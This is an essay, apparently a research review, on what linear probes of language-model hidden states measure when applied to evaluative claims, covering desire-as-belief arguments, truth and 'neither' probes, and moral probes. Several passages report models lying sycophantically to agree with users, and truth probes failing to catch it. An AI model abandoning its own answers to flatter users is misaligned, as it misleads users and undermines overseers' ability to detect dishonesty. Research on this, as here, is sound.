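A system could prefer shorter proposals and be indifferent to everything else about them. Suppose the proposals on debate, interpretability and monitoring are two, three and six pages long. If each proposal's weight is 1 divided by its length, the weights are in the ratio 3:2:1. The score for "X is more promising than Y" could then be X's share of the two proposals' combined weight.

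| Claim | Score | Score for the reverse claim |
|---|---|---|
| Debate is more promising than interpretability | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interpretability is more promising than monitoring | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Debate is more promising than monitoring | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the ranking is transitive. We can also give every complete ranking a probability by drawing the proposals one at a time, with each remaining proposal's chance proportional to its weight, and these probabilities reproduce the table. For example, the chance of drawing debate first and interpretability second is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The system's scores obey the laws of probability exactly, but they measure only page length.

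Rewording would expose this system, since padding the debate proposal to seven pages would move it to the bottom. A liking for debate as a subject would be harder to detect, because it could persist however the proposal was worded. Evidence would better distinguish such a liking from a belief. If the system learned that judges in a large experiment did no better after watching debates, a belief that debate is promising should weaken, but a liking for the subject might not.

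The remaining requirement is use, which means that the model must draw on the state as a belief when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper into the rain. Researchers could push the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the state as a belief. To test a research judgment, researchers could shift the state for "debate is promising" and see whether the model's funding advice changes.

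However, desires also guide choices, and causal tests of preference depend on that. A better test would vary the goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive as much as one that is trying to tell the truth. So researchers could ask the model which approach a funder should support to make progress, and then which approach a character in a story should recommend to waste a rival's money. Strengthening a belief that debate is promising should make the model recommend debate more often in the first case and less often in the second. Strengthening a desire to see debate funded could make it recommend debate in both.

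### Believing that something is good and wanting it

Beliefs and desires also have different standards of correctness. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the standard for belief is truth. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, my belief is mistaken even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. Imagining that I am the head chef, or wanting to be, isn't mistaken just because I'm not one.

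Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to predict text has any states with this standard, because its states only have to help with prediction. Further training that rewards truthful answers may supply the standard, but they acknowledge that human raters can only reward answers they believe to be true. This makes little difference for statements about Paris. But when raters disagree about a research judgment because they weigh outcomes differently, each can only reward agreement with their own verdict. The model's state may then be correct, by the standard its training gave it, when it matches the rater's verdict.

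Believing that something is good still seems closely tied to wanting it. Perhaps a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as they believe it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis called this thesis "desire as belief" and argued in 1988 and 1996 that it leads to contradiction. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) restates his argument in a few steps.

Take a researcher whose lab may fund work on debate. Let A be the claim that the lab funds it, and G the claim that it would be good if the lab did. P(G) is the researcher's credence in G, and V(A) is how much the researcher wants A, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The premises are:

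1. Desire as belief: V(A) = P(G), and this stays true whatever the researcher learns.
2. Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how much the researcher wants A.
3. Updating: on learning some claim E, the researcher's credence in G becomes P(G | E), the credence in G given E.

Suppose the researcher learns A. By premise 3 the new credence in G is P(G | A), and by premise 1 this is also the new strength of the desire. By premise 2 the desire is as strong as before, when it equalled P(G). So P(G | A) = P(G), which means A and G are independent.

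The trouble is that learning something else can destroy this independence. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) gives the case of learning that at least one of the two claims is true. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A and G | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| A, not G | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| G, not A | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |

Before, P(G) and P(G | A) were both 1/2. Afterwards, P(G) is 2/3 and P(G | A) is still 1/2. If the researcher then learns that the lab is funding debate, premises 1 and 3 require the desire to fall from 2/3 to 1/2, but premise 2 requires it to stay at 2/3. Lewis rejected desire as belief and kept the other two premises.

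Many who replied to Lewis blame invariance instead. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a claim's desirability is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. People who are almost certain that they will survive the day won't be excited to hear it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* concludes that invariance contradicts this decision theory, because a claim's news value approaches zero as the claim becomes certain. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis needed an assumption that his own principles refute.

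Lewis defended invariance by considering possibilities described in enough detail to include what is good in them, for example one where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever. He thought we value such a possibility by the standard built into it, so our own opinions about what is good, and changes in them, make no difference. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that this defence requires claims that evaluate themselves, and that someone can accept ordinary claims about goodness without accepting those.

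Bradley and List distinguish facts from evaluations. If a person's credences about facts are independent of their credences about evaluations, and the person learns only facts, all of Lewis's premises can hold together. Learning that "at least one of A and G is true" breaks this independence because the claim combines a fact with an evaluation. Where facts and evaluations are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason to expect invariance. They imagine someone who jumps well, sprints badly and hopes that athletic ability depends mainly on jumping. If this person learned that they were going to sprint well, they might instead hope that it depends mainly on sprinting.

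Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, instead let the meaning of "good" depend on the attitudes of the person using it. When the researcher's credences change, "it would be good if the lab funded debate" may express a different claim, so Lewis's calculation no longer applies. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. The reply also has the same problem with disagreement as contextualism. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

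### How good, and how likely to be good

If these replies succeed, Lewis hasn't shown that wanting something must differ from believing it good. But the simple version of desire as belief has another problem, which matters more for probes. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* describes a sailing trip on which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good and that saving both would be good, but saving both is about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone. No credence can exceed 1, so if desires equalled credences, our credence that saving Ann would be good could be at most about 0.5, which is absurd.

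Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids the problem by matching desire to expected goodness:

V(A) = sum over i of i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

Suppose an evaluator is certain that a tool for finding software bugs would be good, and values it at 1. The evaluator has only a 0.3 credence that a new oversight method would be good, but values it at 100 if it is good and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 30. A perfect belief probe would rank the tool first, while a perfect probe for strength of desire would rank the method first. A score of 0.9 on "this approach is promising" might therefore mean that the evaluator is nearly certain the approach passes some modest threshold, or it might mean that the approach is extremely promising.

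Some philosophers deny that desires are separate from evaluative beliefs. *Desire as Belief* (Gregory, 2021) defends the view that a desire is a belief with a certain normative content. If so, a probe that tracked what a model wants would track one kind of evaluative belief. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack, 2023) describes the main rival view, that a desire involves something like a perceptual appearance of value. A desire might then persist despite evidence against it, as an optical illusion does, so news of a failed debate experiment could still help distinguish a liking from a belief.

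*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) suggests that Lewis's argument about rational agents may apply only to hyper-idealised ones. Language models probably aren't like that, so the argument can't rule out a model in which one internal direction serves as both belief and desire. Researchers would have to check for this using cases like the bug tool and the oversight method, where belief and desire give different rankings.

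### Whether the number is a credence at all

Reading a probe's score as a credence assumes that the model has credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make three claims. Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. For example, researchers who want honest models distinguish measuring a model's real confidence from getting well-calibrated probabilities out of it, since a model could produce those by imitating a well-calibrated person. Their metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, but the evidence is inconclusive. Their epistemic claim is that even if credences exist, the usual techniques may fail to measure them, so most statements about how confident a model is could be false.

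In discussing the metaphysical claim, Keeling and Street accept that probes can predict the truth of statements better than chance, which suggests that the hidden states contain information about truth. But a probe could do this by detecting desires, if the model's desire for a statement to be true were correlated with its truth. This is unlikely for statements about cities but much more plausible for research judgments, because a model is likely to choose the approaches it rates highly.

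The other techniques also have problems. A model picks its words partly at random, so a single reply of "75%" could have been a different number. Asking many times and counting the answers helps, but the counts depend on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely words. A model that answers "Yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, and "No" otherwise, would answer "Yes" 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, typically 1, but they still see no established reason to think the frequencies reflect credences.

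A third technique uses the model's probabilities for its next words. Hofweber and colleagues define the credence in a claim as the probability of answers that agree with it, divided by the total probability of answers that agree or disagree. Keeling and Street reject a formula of this form because it ignores answers like "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave out these hedges in order to ask separately whether a model's hedges match its credences.

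The dispute matters most for questions that attract hedged answers. Suppose a model is asked whether debate is promising, and it gives "yes" and its equivalents a probability of 0.12, "no" and its equivalents 0.04, and answers such as "it depends" the remaining 0.84. The formula returns 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75, which looks like fairly confident agreement, even though the model would usually give a hedged answer.

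For factual questions and forecasts, a well-calibrated score is useful to an engineer whether or not it is a credence. But the purely evaluative part of a research judgment has no track record to check calibration against, so the case for trusting a score there depends much more on showing that it measures something the model believes.

### Asserting and believing

Hofweber and colleagues note that their formula captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers and fails for a model that can lie. Answers can also be flattery. Herrmann and Levinstein say that fine-tuning on human feedback partly makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

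Moore's paradox illustrates how assertion and belief are connected in people. The sentence "Debate is promising, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it sounds absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences of this form about everyday facts, such as whether a gate is closed, spoken by a character called Robin. Overall, the models found them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, models that reasoned before answering accepted the sentences 53 percentage points more often, compared with an increase of 6 points for ordinary sentences.

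The models seem to have reached these verdicts largely by recalling a rule. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Several models also judged that a speaker who had good evidence for a claim but didn't believe it would not say such a sentence, then picked that speaker when asked who might have said it. Zheng and colleagues tested how models interpret Robin, not whether the models' own assertions match their beliefs, but the results show that a model can know how assertion works without consistently applying that knowledge.

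Researchers could adapt the worksheet to test a probe by having a model write "debate is promising" once as sincere advice and once as a line copied from an advertisement, then comparing the probe's scores. The score should be lower for the copied line if it tracks assertion, but about the same in both cases if it tracks belief.

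## What a true-or-false probe returns when a claim has no settled truth value

A two-class truth probe gives every input a score between 0 and 1, whether the text is "Paris is in France", "Debate is promising" or "Please pass the salt". If the hidden state for "Please pass the salt" were (2, 3), the earlier toy probe, with w = (3, 1) and b = −9, would return 0.5. If the hidden state were (5, 1), the probe would return more than 0.99, even though a request is neither true nor false.

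On some philosophical accounts, a research judgment such as "debate is promising" has no truth value, or has one only relative to a standard. The probe still returns a number for it, and readers could mistake 0.5 for indecision or 0.99 for firm belief.

### Four explanations for a middling score

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a score of 0.5 can have several explanations. At least four could apply to a research judgment.

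The model's information may support "true" and "false" about equally, even for a claim that will turn out to be one or the other, such as "Debate will halve judges' errors within five years."

A claim may score near the boundary between true and false only because it is unlike the statements used to train the probe. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities may be uninformative for other kinds of text. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on very different ones. The conclusion of that work was that models encode several notions of truthfulness rather than one.

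The claim may have no truth value, like the request for salt.

A probe may also read the model's hidden state before the model has worked out an answer. The fragment "Boston is in" isn't yet a claim. A complete sentence can pose the same problem if checking it takes more computation than the model has done by the full stop. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict that a model's answer will be correct. Early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, the hidden states added little to predictions based on question difficulty when compared across questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

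Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by changing the set-up. If the model is unsure, putting decisive evidence in the prompt should move the score. If it hasn't worked out the answer, letting it reason in writing first should help. If the input is unlike the probe's training data, retraining the probe on similar examples should help, although that requires labels. A claim with no truth value might keep a middling score through all three changes, but so might a question that is too hard for the model.

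### Extreme scores for invented cities

To study claims that are neither true nor false, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names that resemble real ones and put them into templates, producing statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They did the same with invented medicines, diseases and nouns, and checked databases and word lists to make sure the names weren't real. A model can't have learned anything about Staakess, so they count these statements as "neither" for the model.

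They then tested two-way probes trained only on real true and false statements. They added conformal prediction so that these probes could abstain. This method uses a separate set of labelled statements (the calibration set) to decide how well a score must fit a label before the probe may assign that label. For a statement at a signed distance s from the boundary, the misfit is exp(−s) for "true" and exp(s) for "false".

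Suppose 90% of the calibration statements have a misfit of at most 0.61 for their correct label. A new statement at s = 0.2 has a misfit of 0.82 for "true" and 1.22 for "false". Both are above 0.61, so the statement counts as "neither". A statement at s = 3 has a misfit of 0.05 for "true" and gets that label.

The method guarantees that the correct label passes the test at least 90% of the time on average, but only if new statements resemble the calibration set, and statements about invented cities don't. This measure of misfit also treats a very high score as very strong support for "true", so it can flag middling scores but not extreme ones.

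One of the probes accounts for negation separately. It labelled nearly all the invented-city statements false on Google's Gemma-2-9B, but labelled 98% of them true on the chat version of the same model. For real cities, it labelled between 85% and 94% of true and false statements correctly on both models. Half of the invented-city statements were negations, saying that a city is *not* located in a country, so the probe was labelling statements and their negations both false on one model and nearly always both true on the other.

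The training data didn't determine where invented cities should fall, and they happened to fall on opposite sides in the two models. An extreme score for "debate is promising" could be a similar accident, so it doesn't show that the claim has a truth value or that the model has a firm view of it.

### A probe with a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL, sorts statements into true, false and neither. It combines three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two along its own direction, so a statement can score low on "true" without scoring high on "false".

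The probe also reads every token instead of only the last one. Labels apply to whole statements, so training has to find out which tokens carry the signal, a set-up called multiple-instance learning. The "true" probe, for example, takes three steps to train:

1. Fit a first classifier that separates the most informative tokens in true statements from all other tokens.
2. Keep the tokens that score above a threshold and belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
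3. Fit the final classifier to separate these tokens from all the rest.

A statement's score on each probe is the highest score among its tokens. After rescaling, the three scores z become probabilities that add up to 1:

p(true) = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

The formulas for "false" and "neither" have the same form. These probabilities aren't calibrated, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply conformal prediction again, and the probe abstains if no label fits well enough or if more than one does.

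The probe was tested on 16 open base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It labelled between 94% and 100% of the "neither" statements correctly for every model and topic, but it also abstained on 11% to 18% of the true statements about real cities. The probe transferred between topics. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on word definitions scored 0.96 on cities and 0.75 on medicines, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

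The models clearly encode something that sets the "neither" statements apart, but it may be the unfamiliarity of their names rather than their lack of a truth value. Every "neither" statement used invented names, and none was a value judgment. Detecting unfamiliar names would also explain why the probe transfers from invented nouns to invented cities. "Debate is promising" contains no unfamiliar words, so a probe of this kind might never classify it as "neither".

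Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition also groups unknown claims with claims that have no truth value. A statement is "neither" if the model assigns both it and its negation a probability below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a forecast that the model considers 70% likely would be "neither", even though it will turn out to be true or false.

An earlier three-class probe has a similar limitation. *Does It Know?* adds an "uncertain" class to the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, and proposes testing it on news events that happened after a model's training data ends. Claims about those events are true or false, but the model couldn't have learned which. Using the "uncertain" class to discard doubtful predictions made the remaining ones more accurate. This helps in deciding when to ignore a probe, but it can't show whether a claim has a settled truth value.

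### Relabelling "neither" statements

A researcher might include claims without a settled truth value in the training data and label them true or false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how this affects the way a probe classifies ordinary factual claims. They used the same 16 models and the same invented names, and added statements about fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Their "neither" statements also included no value judgments, and they leave disputed claims to future work.

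They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled the statements containing invented names as true, retrained the probe, and counted the original true statements that the first probe had accepted but the retrained one rejected. They repeated this with the fictional statements and, as a control, with random vectors whose overall distribution resembled that of hidden states.

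| Relabelled as true | Cities: true statements lost | Medicines: true statements lost | Word definitions: true statements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The strongest evidence comes from word definitions. The original probe accepted only about 70% of the true definitions, so losing 32.7% of all true definitions meant losing nearly half of those it had accepted. For cities, the invented names did barely more damage than random vectors.

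Dies and colleagues attribute the difference between invented names and fiction to familiarity. They found that hidden states for statements with invented names lie close to those for factual statements, while those for well-known fiction form a more distinct cluster. A probe can probably move a distant cluster to the "true" side without changing much else, but moving a cluster that lies among the facts also shifts the boundary between true and false facts.

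The models' answers also changed more after statements about invented names than after fiction. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the relabelled statements into a prompt as background and then asked about a real fact. Models stopped accepting 21% to 36% of the true statements after reading about invented names, and 18% to 26% after reading fiction. Some of the change may come from adding 100 strange sentences to the prompt, but that would affect both conditions.

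The statement about Bikini Bottom is true by the standard of a cartoon, much as contextualists think "debate is promising" can be true by the speaker's standard. When Dies and colleagues relabelled only the fictional statements that are true within their own stories, the loss on word definitions fell from 4.1% to 1.2%. These labels may have fitted the hidden states better because the models encode what is true within a story. But this condition also relabelled fewer statements, which could explain the smaller loss.

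It is unclear whether evaluative claims would behave more like fiction or more like invented names. Their wording is familiar, but they are about the real world and often appear alongside facts. A researcher who wants to include evaluative claims in the training data could train the probe twice, labelling the claims true the first time and false the second, and check whether its classifications of ordinary facts change.

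### Claims that take several steps to check

A truth probe can also fail on claims that do have a settled truth value. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that take more and more steps to check. In one set, each statement gives the number of cities in a list of five that belong to a certain country, so checking it means locating each city and keeping count. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which the model can check without really counting, reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Performance began to drop at three cities.

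Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes could separate correct sums like "37 + 15 = 52" from incorrect ones, but the hidden states for right and wrong answers overlapped more as Poulis and colleagues added operations. With three operations and a prompt asking whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59. The signal for arithmetic also appeared in later layers than the one for simple facts, so a layer that works well for "Paris is in France" may be too early for a claim that needs calculation.

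The truth direction a probe finds can also depend on whether an instruction precedes the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular in many layers, whereas different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Adding the instruction sometimes improved transfer. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to city statements without the instruction but averaged 0.96 with it. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore read the wrong direction when used while a model is reviewing a proposal.

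Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and probed only the last token. Larger models may work out more by the end of a sentence. Poulis and colleagues also used longer statements for the harder cases, and they didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some low scores may reflect questions the models couldn't answer.

Even so, a judgment that weighs many considerations is likely to be a hard case. One example is the claim that approach 1 is more promising than approach 2 by researcher A's weights. Even with the odds given, checking this claim takes four multiplications and two additions before the comparison. That is twice as many operations as in the hardest sums that Poulis and colleagues used. In a real case, the model would also have to estimate the odds. If it hasn't done this work by the time it reaches the full stop, no probe can read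 the result there.

The model might also take a shortcut, as it apparently did with lists of two cities, by recalling in a single step that people often call debate promising. The probe might then return a confident score that reflects debate's reputation rather than any weighing of outcomes. Researchers could test for this with made-up approaches that have stated odds but no reputation. They could also let the model reason in writing before applying the probe, although the hidden state might then mostly reflect the verdict the model had just written.

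### What a "neither" class would need

For a "neither" class to cover evaluative claims, its training examples would have to separate the lack of a truth value from unfamiliarity.

| | Settled truth value | No settled truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | "Paris is in France" | "Debate is promising", on some accounts |
| Little-known or invented names | "Dharān is in Ecuador" (false) | "Staakess is in Marbate" |

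Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's data include obscure real cities, so they cover every cell except the top right. The fictional statements of Dies and colleagues come closer to filling that cell, but each statement is still correct or incorrect according to a story.

The examples should also include claims that lack a settled answer for different reasons. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026), which studies models' written answers instead of their hidden states, separates paradoxes, unknown facts, vague statements, moral conflicts and future events. It predicts that models will rate a moral conflict high on both truth and falsity, and an unknown fact high on indeterminacy. A research judgment can be vague, depend on the future and involve conflicting goals all at once.

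The three-class probe's formula would hide some of these differences. Scores of 3 for true, 3 for false and 0 for neither give probabilities of about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Scores of 0, 0 and −3 give the same probabilities. The first set could mean strong reasons on both sides, and the second could mean little support for either. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look at the scores as well as the probabilities.

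Comparing pairs of sentences could help check what the "neither" class detects. "Debate is promising" leaves the standard open, while a longer version could state the odds, the weights and the rival approach. If the longer version gets just as high a "neither" score, the probe may be responding to the word "promising".

Someone still has to label the probe's training examples. A realist would label "debate is promising" true or false, and an expressivist might label it neither, so a probe trained on either set of labels couldn't settle their dispute. Researchers could instead record whether well-informed judges still disagree about a claim after agreeing on the odds. For researchers A and B, the claim that approach 1 is more promising than approach 2 would be labelled "disputed" when approach 1's chance of full success is 0.10 and "agreed" when it is 0.25. A probe trained on many such labels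 might estimate how much a verdict depends on who is judging.

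## Moral judgments: what probes trained on right and wrong detect

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, one way of decoding hidden states should work across subjects. Moral judgments are a useful test of whether uniformity extends to evaluative claims, because people agree on many moral judgments. Hardly anyone approves of lying to a jury, so researchers can label that case without first deciding how to weigh different outcomes. If a probe trained on facts also works on moral cases, it might work on research judgments too, but that depends on what the moral labels record.

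### Truth probes that transfer to moral cases

The best evidence that truth probes extend to evaluative claims comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical (99 < 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. The first four contain about 1,200 statements each, half of them true. Some false versions add "not" and others change a number or a name, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation. The ethical set has 4,000 short items from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday actions labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

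The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Ying and colleagues presented each factual statement as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact, averaged the layer 33 hidden states over the reply's tokens, and fitted a logistic regression. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

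The probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with the user claiming expertise and stating a preferred answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. Ying and colleagues compared these switched replies with replies where the user had named the model's original answer, so every reply agreed with the user but only the switched ones contradicted the model's earlier answer. The truth probes could barely tell the two apart, with an AUROC of about 0.55, so it is unclear whether they track the model's view or the user's.

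The truth probes again had an AUROC of about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Here Ying and colleagues counted false statements as honest, because the user expected them, and true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score near 0, and one that tracked whether the reply met the user's expectations would score near 1. The truth probes didn't consistently track either property.

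A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. The hidden states therefore contain the information needed to detect sycophantic lies, but the researchers needed labelled examples to find it. A truth probe could fail on research judgments in the same way, and nobody would notice without labelled research judgments to test it on.

Training a model to be an assistant may have made sycophantic lying harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on the four non-moral kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, which had not had this training. They scored 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

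### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues found evidence that the five kinds of truth do not all depend on a single direction in the model, even though probes transfer well between them. They altered the hidden states so that no linear probe could do better than chance on one kind of truth, then retrained probes for the other kinds. If all five kinds had depended on a single direction, every retrained probe would have failed, but they still worked almost perfectly on their own kind of truth. They did, however, stop transferring to some of the others.

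They also trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process with a new probe. The first direction they removed worked on every dataset, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a benchmark about concealing insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked on one kind of truth and were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that the hidden states contain truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth may mix general and specific directions.

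This helps explain how two probes can have very different directions and still agree. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all dimensions of the hidden state equally, but a dimension that hardly varies can't affect the ranking much. Ying and colleagues therefore used a version that weights dimensions by how much the data vary:

similarity(u, v) = u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

u and v are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the numbers in the hidden states vary and how they vary together. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98, because both probes rank statements almost entirely by the first number.

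The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, confirmed the relationship in three models and 24 datasets, and derived it mathematically. Over most of the range, AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.56 × weighted similarity, so the score of 0.55 on sycophantic lying corresponds to a similarity of about 0.09. Two probes with near-perpendicular directions, like those Poulis and colleagues found with and without an instruction, may therefore still rank statements similarly. But calculating the weighted similarity requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind, so we can't use it to find out in advance whether a truth probe will work on research judgments.

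The general direction may also be better for detecting truth than for controlling answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered factual questions, steering along the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the experiment didn't test moral verdicts.

### What the moral labels record

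"Truth" describes the ethical dataset less well than the other four. "Paris is the capital of France" is true or false. One of the ethical items, "I told the jury the correct information", reports what somebody did, and the report could be false even though the conduct it describes is acceptable. Ying and colleagues define ethical truth as behaviour generally recognised as ethical, which suggests that their labels record whether the conduct is acceptable.

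Their prompts, however, add a moral claim. The user's message describes the action, the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and the probe reads only the hidden states of the reply. The label might therefore record whether this verdict agrees with the benchmark. What the transfer shows depends on how Ying and colleagues set the label, which they don't explain.

The table crosses the item about the jury with both verdicts, and does the same for an invented item about lying.

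| Action | Verdict | Is the conduct acceptable? | Is the verdict favourable? | Does the verdict fit the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the jury the correct information | "This is not wrong" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Told the jury the correct information | "This is wrong" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lied to the jury | "This is not wrong" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lied to the jury | "This is wrong" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Across the four rows, each column of labels is unrelated to the other two, so a probe that tracked only whether the conduct is acceptable would have an AUROC of 0.5 on whether the verdict fits.

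If the dataset contains all four combinations and the labels record whether the verdict fits, the model represents commonly accepted moral verdicts much as it represents true statements, which would be good evidence for uniformity. If the labels record conduct, the transfer means good conduct and true statements score high on the same direction, so the probe might track some general kind of goodness.

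If every action in a dataset came with the fitting verdict, the dataset would contain only the top and bottom rows, and a probe could predict the label from the word "not" alone. The transfer is evidence that the probe did not do this. "Not" would mark acceptable conduct in such a dataset, but it often marks a false statement in the factual datasets, so a probe that relied on it should have transferred badly.

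Other researchers have reused the data without settling the question. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) treats all five sets as pairs of true and false statements. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), which studies how social pressure changes models' moral answers, treats the original ETHICS labels more cautiously, as a working reference rather than objective moral truth.

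To distinguish between these readings, a dataset would need all four combinations, with a probe's AUROC reported for each column. Its moral claims, such as "It is wrong to return a lost wallet", would have the same form as its factual ones, and the verdict words would vary. Many of the actions should have nothing to do with honesty, since the jury item is about saying true things.

The researchers should also check how well a classifier that sees only the wording transfers. Garg trained one on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one number is smaller, and it got every answer wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probe on a 13-billion-parameter model did almost as badly, with 7% accuracy, while their probe on a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%. For moral judgments, the equivalent test would be to train on statements that call an action "acceptable" and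 test on statements that call one "unacceptable".

Like the statements about cities, such a dataset couldn't separate truth from what most people accept. But researchers can test a probe on claims that groups are known to disagree about. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained a morality probe on 4,000 pairs of uncontroversial actions, such as honestly reporting sick and lying about being sick. These labels clearly record conduct, since the probe reads the hidden state before the model gives a verdict. They then applied the probe to actions on divisive topics such as abortion and gun ownership, while prompting the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probe's ratings slanted towards the persona's politics, so its score depended on the viewpoint the model adopted as well as on the action.

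### Detecting a moral topic

Some probes that researchers call moral detect whether a sentence raises a moral concern, not whether anyone in it behaved well. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six such probes, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about its concern from neutral sentences on similar subjects.

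The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions built the same way from non-moral concepts. The base models in this study therefore distinguish the concerns but also represent something the concerns have in common. This could be morality or the emotional weight of the sentences, an alternative that Reblitz-Richardson notes the study didn't rule out.

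Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The probes separated dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94% accuracy, and their directions were only partly combinations of the directions for the two concerns. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the concerns rather than a settled judgment. However, the labels did not record which side was right, so the probes could not have detected a settled judgment even if the model represented one.

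In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared five of the concerns with each other and with breaches of social convention. In seven base models, the resulting directions helped pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with each concern, although some of the differences were small. Training the models as assistants then strengthened some directions and weakened others. Steering along a direction changed how strongly a model endorsed the matching concern on a psychological questionnaire, and the response was as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. These directions therefore affect moral answers, but they mainly encode which concern is at stake.

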